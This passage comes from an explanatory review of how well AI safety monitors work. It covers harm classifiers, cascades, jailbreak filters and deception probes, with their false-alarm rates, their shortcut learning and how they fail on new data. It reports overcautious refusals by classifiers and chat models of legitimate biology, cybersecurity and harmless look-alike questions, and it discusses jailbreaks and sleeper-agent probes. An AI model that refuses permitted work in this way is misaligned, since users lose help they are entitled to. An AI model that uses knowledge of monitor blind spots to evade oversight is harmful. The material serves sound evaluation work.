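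Recent deception probes also typically have an AUROC of 0.90. If 10 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector with 47% recall at a 1% false positive rate, like Al Zami and colleagues' persona direction, would catch about five lies and flag about 100 honest answers. It would be more useful than the Council's polygraph at either of its thresholds, but about 95% of its flags would be wrong.

### Flag rates on real traffic

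Chatbot developers rarely publish their classifiers' precision, but Anthropic has published how much traffic several of its own refuse. Its Constitutional Classifiers are harm classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

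*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four later systems. One is the paper's own version of the first-generation design, which checks prompts and responses separately. An exchange classifier instead reads the response together with the prompt.

| System | Paper | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per million |
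|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype built for attack testing | Sharma | about 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved version | Sharma | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Chemical-weapons version | Sharma | 0.38% more than with no classifier | 3,800 more |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Cunningham | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | Cunningham | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Cunningham | 0.036% | 360 |
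| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Cunningham | 0.050% | 500 |

Sharma and colleagues made the prototype more robust by tolerating false alarms, but it refused nearly half of all users' traffic, which no product could do. For the chemical-weapons version, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single WildChat queries, the rate could be at most 5%.

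Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the 2026 paper, reports an 87% drop in refusals. This compares the new rate of 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, which came from 5,000 sampled conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons only. Compared with the 0.073% from Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, the drop is about 32%. Two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one, whose advantages were lower compute use and resistance to attack. Testers found only one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts.

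The post also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. The two rates are close if nearly all queries are harmless, and the proportion of all queries refused is an upper limit on the FPR. But that proportion doesn't determine precision. At 500 refusals per million queries and 95% recall, precision would be 19% if one query in 10,000 were harmful and 1.9% if one in 100,000 were.

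Even a rate as low as 0.05% can affect many people, because ten million harmless queries would produce 5,000 refusals. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about blocks on apparently harmless content, including structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. Such complaints show what kinds of work set off false alarms, but counting them doesn't measure how often false alarms happen.

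### Error weights for the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind took a different approach to false alarms with its cyberattack probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues didn't fix a target for the FPR. They tried hard limits but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in FPR could push a probe over the limit and change its score abruptly. They instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation data:

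loss = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts had the largest weight because attacks are rare and the goal was to almost never flag an ordinary prompt. Occasional false alarms on security questions were acceptable.

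One can work out what these weights imply about the cost of a missed attack. In use, the expected cost per prompt is

p × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × FPR

The ordinary false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. If p is the fraction of prompts that are attacks, one miss therefore counts (1 − p) / (10p) times as much as one false alarm. When one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that is about 1,000 times as much. Catching one more attack then justifies up to about 1,000 more false alarms, even though the weights seem to penalize false alarms severely.

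An earlier version of the paper used a weight of 1 for missed attacks. The results below are for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. The rewritten attacks are requests that a Gemini model disguised as stories. The last column assumes that one prompt in 10,000 is a plain, short attack.

| Weight on missed attacks | FPR on ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Precision |
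|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 69.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% | 1.3% |

Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks. The change halved the misses on short attacks but cut the estimated precision to about a third of its earlier value. At either setting, a prompt flagged by the probe alone would almost certainly be harmless, so blocking every flagged prompt would mostly inconvenience ordinary users. This is why developers often send flagged cases to a stronger model instead.

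### Cascades

In a two-stage cascade, a screen that uses little compute checks all traffic, and a stronger model that uses more compute checks only what the screen flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Suppose the screen has 98% recall and a 5% FPR, and the stronger model is the detector from the start of this section, with 95% recall and a 1% FPR. If 100 of a million conversations are positive, the screen passes on 98 positives and 49,995 negatives. The stronger model then flags 93 of those positives and 500 of those negatives.

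| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 98 | 49,995 | 0.20% |
| Stronger model alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Cascade | 93 | 500 | 15.7% |

The cascade loses about two positives and removes 95% of the stronger model's false alarms, and the stronger model runs on only 5% of the conversations. The calculation assumes the two stages err independently within each class. For negatives, this means the stronger model is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the screen flagged than any other harmless conversation.

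That is often unrealistic. For example, a chemistry student's question about a toxic gas could easily mislead both stages. In the worst case, all 9,999 negatives that the stronger model would flag are among the 49,995 that the screen passes on. The cascade then has as many false alarms as the stronger model alone, and its precision is about 0.9%. Shared errors on positives help recall, because the cascade misses fewer positives in total when both stages miss the same ones. Its recall can then be as high as the stronger model's 95%.

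Anthropic's figures suggest that a screen doesn't always reduce false alarms. The exchange classifier and the stronger stage of the first cascade each had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. The cascade's screen passed on about 10% of traffic, so if the two stages' errors were independent, it should have removed about 90% of the stronger stage's false alarms. Yet the cascade refused 0.036% of traffic, almost the same as the exchange classifier's 0.038%. This is weak evidence, because the two systems used different models and a screen should not remove correct refusals. But it is consistent with the screen also flagging most of the harmless exchanges that the stronger model wrongly flags.

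The saving in computation is much clearer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), give the cost per input as

cost of the screen + f × cost of the stronger model

where f is the fraction of harmless inputs that the screen passes on. They leave harmful inputs out because they assume these are a negligible share of real traffic. In the first cascade of 2026, the screen cost about a third as much as the stronger model and passed on 10%, so the total was about 0.43 of the stronger model's cost, with the screen responsible for 77% of it. The final system replaced that screen with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing, and passed on 5.5%. The formula gives a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much, which agrees with the published saving.

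A probe's errors may also differ more from the stronger model's than another external classifier's would. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. But their data were attempted jailbreaks, so this is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms on ordinary traffic. The 2025 study is more directly encouraging. Some of its cascades slightly outperformed the strongest model alone, probably because the screen removed more of that model's false alarms than of its correct flags.

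The final 2026 system also uses the probe's score in the second decision, weighting it 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. Of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the classifier, and the two together refuse about 500. In Kramár and colleagues' system, the probe's score alone determines the outcome when it is very high or very low, and only uncertain cases go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A harmless prompt with a very high probe score therefore gets no second check. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

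### When mostly false alarms are acceptable

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If a flag leads only to a further review, and finding one positive is worth the effort of N reviews, the detector is worth using when its precision is above 1/N. For N = 1,000, that threshold is 0.1%.

In the example at the start, a reviewer who needs a minute per flag would spend 168 hours on the 10,094 flags, or about 106 minutes for each positive found. That might be worthwhile for finding people who are planning an attack with a biological weapon, but not for finding insults. At an FPR of 0.01%, the same reviewer would need a little over three hours, or about two minutes for each positive.

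A second check on flagged cases has to be able to establish which flags are correct. The National Research Council notes that doctors use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test usually exists for people who test positive. It found no such test for the polygraph, so agencies could only start a detailed investigation. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. Deception probes could have a similar problem, because a reviewer may have nothing to check a model's statement against when the flagged statement is about the model's own intentions.

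Human reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson cites studies suggesting that most operators in power stations, in paper mills and on ships lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. He expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. If reviewers dismiss half of the true positives because nearly everything they see is harmless, a detector's 95% recall effectively falls to 47.5%. An automated cascade avoids this fatigue by using a second model to check the alarms.

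How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false positives on biology questions because misuse of Fable 5 could be catastrophic. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets some help, but biologists bear nearly all of the burden. An FPR averaged over all traffic would not show this, because most users never ask about biology.

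Another defence of low-precision detectors is that someone who repeatedly misuses a model, or a model that repeatedly misbehaves, needs to be caught only once. The chance of detection grows with the number of harmful requests, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of turns an agent takes. If its errors are independent, a detector with a recall of only 20% has a 98.8% chance of flagging at least one of someone's 20 harmful requests. The developer can therefore set a strict threshold, accepting low recall on each request in exchange for fewer false alarms.

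False alarms also accumulate. Suppose there are 100,000 users, 10 of whom each make 20 harmful requests, while each of the others sends 1,000 harmless messages. With a recall of 20% and an FPR of 0.01%, investigating every user with at least one flag finds nearly all 10 offenders on average, along with about 9,500 innocent users. Requiring at least two flags finds about nine offenders and 470 innocent users. This raises precision from 0.1% to 2% but misses about one offender. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyses a similar compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all, using policies in which the response to a signal involves a waiting time.

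These gains again depend on independent errors. A toxicologist may set off the same false alarm every day, and a disguise that gets one harmful request past a detector will probably work for the next. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years. The Council judged that three polygraph tests in that time would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. Even if the tests were independent and each had the 20% recall of the stricter threshold in the Council's table, the chance of catching him at least once would have been 49%. Catching someone eventually is also of little use if the first request that gets through does the harm, as a request for complete weapon instructions might.

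### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

All these calculations need the base rate, which a developer usually doesn't know. One way to estimate it starts from q, the share of traffic that the detector flags. Collot and colleagues' equation for a judge's measured violation rate also gives q, and solving it for the true rate p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the opening example, q is 1.0094%, the FPR is 1% and recall is 95%. This gives p = 0.0094% / 94% = 0.01%, which is correct.

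The method works well when positives are common. If 10% of conversations were positive, the same detector would flag 10.4% of all conversations. A developer who believed the FPR was 0.5% when it was actually 1% would estimate a base rate of 10.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

When positives are rare, q is almost equal to the FPR, so the estimate depends on the tiny difference between them. An error in the FPR changes the estimated base rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the opening example, assuming an FPR of 0.5% gives a base rate of 0.54%, more than 50 times too high, and assuming 1.1% gives a negative base rate. A test on 1,000 benign cases can't rule out either value. The developer would need about 99 million benign cases to reduce the standard error of the FPR to a tenth of the true base rate. With a detector whose FPR is 0.01%, a million would be enough.

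The FPR also has to be measured on the same kind of traffic, and more data from other sources can't guarantee that. For example, Anthropic's exchange classifier used a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of real traffic. Using 0.1% as the FPR and assuming 95% recall gives an estimated base rate of −0.065%. A base rate can't be negative, so the FPR on Anthropic's traffic was probably lower than on WildChat.

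The flag rate does put an upper limit on the base rate. Because the FPR can't be below zero, the base rate is at most q / TPR, or 0.04% in this case. That limit depends on the TPR in actual use, which may be much lower than in tests. At a TPR of 50%, the limit would be 0.076%.

Reading a random sample of the flagged cases usually gives a better estimate. The sample measures precision directly, and then

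p = q × precision / TPR

with no need to know the FPR. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,094 flags in the example and find nine real positives, the estimated base rate is 0.0096%. The 95% interval, from chance in the sample alone, runs from about 0.005% to 0.018%. Reviewers have to be very accurate, however. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless conversations they read, they would add about ten false positives to the nine real ones and roughly double the estimate.

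## Harm classifiers that learn wording instead of harm

Estimates like these depend on a detector's recall in actual use, which test results can badly overstate. One common cause is that researchers usually take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. The two collections then differ in length, phrasing and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, and a classifier can use any of these differences to predict the label.

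*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how easily a classifier can recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin combined 18 collections totalling about 105,000 prompts. Some, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, hold only malicious prompts. Others hold only benign ones, such as business emails from Enron and the everyday questions and instructions in Dolly. Using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier identified a prompt's collection with 89% accuracy, compared with 14% for always naming the largest collection. If every collection in a dataset belongs to a single class, the source determines the label, so a classifier that recognises the source of 89% of prompts could label at least 89% of them correctly without any information about harm.

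The usual test doesn't expose this shortcut. Researchers test on a random part of their data held back from training, so the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts, and the shortcut works on both.

### Word counts do nearly as well on familiar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what harm probes learn in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a standard classifier on a model's last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. Each training set paired a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of benign ones, and they held back a fifth of the prompts for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

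They then gave the same data to naive Bayes, a simple method that sees only how often words or short word sequences occur. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Naive Bayes calculates the odds that a prompt is harmful as

odds = (harmful prompts / benign prompts) × product of (frequency in harmful prompts / frequency in benign prompts)

where the product runs over the word sequences in the prompt, and both frequencies come from the training data.

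Suppose a training set has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. "How to" is four times as frequent in the harmful prompts as in the benign ones, "to make" is twice as frequent, "make a" is equally frequent, and "a bomb" is ten times as frequent. A classifier that multiplies these ratios puts the odds that "how to make a bomb" is harmful at 4 × 2 × 1 × 10, or 80 to 1. If "a bread" never occurs in the training data, the classifier ignores it and still puts the odds that "how to make a bread" is harmful at 8 to 1.

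The success of naive Bayes shows that this test can't distinguish a probe that recognises harm from one that recognises vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the probes also count words, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has done little beyond looking up the words, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, which supports the same conclusion.

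### What happened on new data

To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues tested probes on collections not used in training. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. All the probes had been at least 98.8% accurate on data from their training collections. The table shows six of the 14 probes, with balanced accuracy calculated from their Dolly and HarmBench results.

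| Probe and harmful training set | Dolly prompts passed as benign | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Balanced accuracy, Dolly and HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BeaverTailsEval | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 0.58 |
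| Qwen2.5 72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, BeaverTailsEval | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 0.54 |
| Always "benign" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The first probe did worse than always answering "benign" on Dolly and no better on HarmBench. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. Larger models didn't help. The probes on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer harmful prompts than those on the smaller models of the same families.

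Part of the collapse could come from a badly placed threshold, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, rather than AUROC. For the first probe in the table, 10.2% of Dolly prompts scored above the threshold and no HarmBench prompt did, so at least 10.2% of Dolly-HarmBench pairs are in the wrong order. That limits its AUROC to about 0.90, but the probe could still rank prompts usefully, even though it catches no HarmBench prompts at its trained threshold.

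### Harmless prompts in harmful phrasing

In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier that recognised harm would label these rewrites harmless. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful, depending on the model and the training data.

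GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites so that they kept their meaning but lost their original phrasing. Most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign collection:

| Model and harmful collection | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
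| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The content was harmless both before and after the rewording, so the change in phrasing must account for the difference. It is less clear which aspect of the phrasing matters. Wang and colleagues point to the way harmful collections word their instructions. But GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, which produced some odd sentences, and rewording would have made those more natural too. Testing the probes on a fourth set, the original harmful prompts reworded in the same way, would show whether they respond to harmful content at all without the familiar phrasing. The poor results on new collections suggest that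 they respond only weakly.

Individual words matter as well. Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe questions from *XSTest* (2023), which resemble harmful requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. *XSTest* was built to test chat models, and it found that several models refused such questions because the models were too sensitive to certain words. One configuration of Llama 2 called a question about blowing up a balloon "not meaningful".

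*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect from vocabulary. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far below chance, so the remaining text must still have differed between the classes, but the probes ranked the classes in reverse order.

The language models seem to contain more information about harm than these probes extract. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were 96.5% to 100% correct on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, far better than the probes did on unfamiliar collections. However, the harmful and harmless prompts in these four collections are easy to tell apart, and naive Bayes also does it well. The harmless rewrites and the *XSTest* questions would have been a harder test.

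The choice of test set can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, built a classifier that turns a prompt into a vector and checks whether it lies closer to known safe texts or known unsafe ones. They compared it with the safety classifier WildGuard:

| Detector | AUROC on HarmBench | AUROC on *XSTest* |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to known texts | 0.987 | 0.625 |
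| WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.982 |

Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the similarity of HarmBench's requests, which are commands that form a tight cluster. Someone who chose a detector by its HarmBench score would therefore get the one that can barely tell safe questions from unsafe ones when they share vocabulary. WildGuard's lower HarmBench score may partly result from defining harm differently, because HarmBench also covers copyright, among other things.

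### Safety filters that react to the form of a request

Commercial and open-source filters can have the same weakness. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five of them on a benchmark called BELLS, which contains 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful requests in plain form, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The researchers also gave the prompts to general models such as GPT-4, with a short instruction to answer 0 for benign and 1 for harmful.

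The BELLS score is a form of balanced accuracy. It gives a quarter of its weight to recall on plain harmful requests, a quarter to recall on jailbreak versions, and half to the share of plain benign requests that pass.

| Detector | Recall, plain requests | Recall, jailbreak versions | FPR, plain benign requests | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple instruction | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
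| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple instruction | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |
| Always "benign" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

The headings of the two recall columns appear to be swapped in the paper's table, because the paper's results by type of harm match the order given here.

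LLM Guard caught four in five harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks, but almost none of the same kind of request in plain words. Prompt Guard and LangKit show a milder version of this pattern. All three filters mostly detect jailbreak phrasing rather than harm. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also often flagged benign requests phrased as jailbreaks. The BELLS score excludes those false alarms because the researchers considered such cases ambiguous, which helps LLM Guard reach 0.70.

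Filtering for jailbreak wording is defensible. Few people put an ordinary question inside a jailbreak, so the disguise is a warning sign, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were mainly designed to look for it. But a developer who relies on such a filter needs another one for harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and high recall on jailbreaks isn't evidence that the filter recognises harm.

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised filters. However, the lowest-scoring general model, Mistral Large at 0.825, was barely ahead of NeMo, a filter that itself uses a general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because it produced the first version of the dataset's labels, but that can't explain the other general models' scores.

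*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to the benchmark, tested 33 systems and found that the best specialised classifiers had caught up with general models on plain requests. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of 300 benign ones, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with an FPR of 0.3%. The benign requests were deliberately unambiguous, so these rates don't show how either model handles questions like those in *XSTest*.

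Dedicated jailbreak detectors still reacted to how a request was worded. Their median false positive rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard had the highest recall on jailbreaks, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

Waibl and colleagues also found a confounder in their own test set. A small Mistral model initially caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. But an uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, so a detector that recognised Mistral's style could use it as a sign of harm. When the researchers had another model paraphrase those 380 prompts, the Mistral detector's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A difference in authorship within a test set can therefore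 favour one detector, and people reading the prompts would probably never notice it.

### Does broader training solve the problem?

Defenders of probes can reply that Wang and colleagues trained theirs on only one harmful collection and one benign one, so nothing in the data penalized probes for using phrasing. More varied training data would make such shortcuts less reliable and might leave harm as the best predictor.

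Fomin's main experiment tests this directly. It trains a probe on all the collections but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection. Some of the results are for the same model and test collections that Wang and colleagues used:

| Training data for the Llama 3.1 8B probe | Dolly prompts passed as benign | AdvBench prompts caught | HarmBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
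| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 94.2% | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 86.0% | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| All of Fomin's collections except the one tested | 99.6% | 90.8% | 42.8% |

Broad training helps a great deal, but the probe still misses more than half of HarmBench. Its AUROC was 0.996 when every collection appeared in training and 0.912 on collections left out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. The Llama probe was less accurate than a majority-class baseline on two of the six unfamiliar collections that contain both classes. Fomin warns that the drop could be larger in real use if the collections resemble each other.

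Removing the shortcuts is harder than adding data. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including class balancing and reweighting, and none closed the gap. One remedy deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source. This lowered accuracy on unfamiliar collections by 1.75 points, probably because those directions also carry some information about harm.

The best-known positive result comes from McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes detect high-stakes interactions, conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They had GPT-4o write the training examples and noticed that the first ones relied on particular words. They then had it invent situations before writing requests for each one in several languages, lengths and tones. They also used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be predicted from words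 such as "minor" or "trivial".

The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six test sets unlike the training data, five of them from real sources such as doctor-patient dialogues and mental-health posts. Each test set contains high-stakes and low-stakes cases from the same source, so a probe can't tell them apart by recognising the source. This is good evidence that a probe can learn something that carries over to new kinds of text, and it rules out the explanation that best fits Wang and colleagues' results.

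The high-stakes result is weaker evidence that a probe can recognise harm, because a high-stakes request can be harmless, as when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed some pills. A probe for high stakes can therefore rely on the subject of a conversation, which is closely tied to vocabulary, whereas a harm probe has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. The filtering also didn't remove the influence of single words. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

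The test results probably overstate the probes' performance somewhat. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe gets credit for reproducing GPT-4o's judgements, although people who checked samples mostly agreed with those judgements. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. Even so, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried. They conclude that the probes could serve as a first filter but not as the only monitor where false alarms affect users directly.

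*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives a more direct answer for harm. Its probes classify whether an assistant's reply could harm someone, and three of its four test sets pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply. A probe that used only the subject of the prompt would have an AUROC of 0.5 on those three. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose probe had caught nothing on HarmBench, using 590 conversations written by language models. These models were given the definition of harm and one pair of examples, but no information about the test data. The mean AUROC over the four sets was 0.87 to 0.89, depending on which model wrote the conversations.

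Probes trained on narrow data do worse here too. When Checkervarty trained a harm probe on one kind of real conversation and tested it on the others, the typical AUROC was 0.75. More varied training data also helped the Gemini probes, according to their developers.

Wording could still contribute to the better scores. In one of the three paired sets, every harmless reply is a stock refusal, which a probe can recognise without detecting harm. The other two sets are better evidence that a probe detects harm, because both replies in each pair recommend an action in a moral dilemma and only one recommendation is harmful. When the training conversations were written to match the kinds of test data, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.97 on those two sets, but only 0.74 on the fourth set, where the harmful and harmless conversations start from different prompts.

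## Deception probes that track the prompt, the persona or the model

Deception probes can also learn shortcuts, most commonly from the prompt. The easiest way for researchers to get lies for training and testing is to tell a model to lie or give it a character to play who would lie. They then collect truthful answers from the same model under a different system prompt, so the prompt alone reveals the label.

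Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how well this shortcut works when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common. A detector that calls an answer a lie whenever the instruction was deceptive has an accuracy of

½ × [(1 − h) + d]

where h is the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d is the share under the deceptive one. If a model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, reading the instruction is 94% accurate. If the researchers also discard answers in which the model disobeyed, it is 100% accurate.

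### The same answers under one persona

The dataset behind the Moon-landing example has this flaw, and von Klinski and colleagues built a second version to remove it. The second version uses 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Three language models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

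In the second version, both answers follow the persona's prompt, as if the model had given both in character. The instruction to be a staunch conspiracy theorist now comes before both the statement that the Moon landing was real and the one about the Hollywood set, so the prompt no longer indicates which answer is false. As a control, the researchers also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

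They tested eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for seven of them and one new probe on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the personas. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The "Did you lie?" probe, from Cooney and colleagues, uses activations from the model's yes-or-no reply to that question. Anthropic's researchers used the "helpful AI" probe on sleeper agents.

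| Training data of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
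| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Two probes that scored well in the first column rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones in the second. Both columns use the same answers, and only the prompt before the true ones differs. The "helpful AI" probe, which reached an AUROC of 99.3% on sleeper agents, is barely above chance even in the first column.

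DolusChat, the training set of the most stable earlier probe, pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the prompt carries no information about the label and the probe could not learn to rely on it. But training data can't be the whole explanation. The first two probes in the table use nearly the same data and differ in fitting method and layer, yet the first falls to 0.438 and the second only to 0.824. Their order reverses on Gemma 3 27B, where the first scores 0.613 and the second 0.201.

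One might suspect that the probes fail simply because the model would not normally give a truthful answer in character. The control argues against that, because the model would not normally give the conspiracy theorist's answer as an assistant either, and most probes do well there. A better explanation is that a probe responds both to falsehood and to disobedience. Suppose it gives 2 points for a false answer and 3 for an answer that goes against the system prompt:

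| | Score of the false answer | Score of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer under its own prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Both under the persona prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Both under the assistant prompt | 5 | 0 |

This imaginary probe ranks the answers correctly in the first and third cases and backwards in the second, with the widest gap in the third. The "Did you lie?" probe has the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.901, 0.328 and 0.991.

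### Setting truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation and two others with small datasets in which truth runs against some other feature.

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After 16 rounds, the model is far more likely to give the wrong answer next, though normally the right answer is more likely. In the original persona data, the truthful answer was more likely in 83% of pairs, so a probe could pass by measuring how likely an answer is rather than whether it is truthful.

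In the persona-belief test, the system prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and it allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, therefore contradicts Nora's belief without disobeying any instruction.

The compliance test requires the answer to a sum to be in square brackets. The true answer is written as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false answer is written as [11], which follows it.

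| Training data of the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
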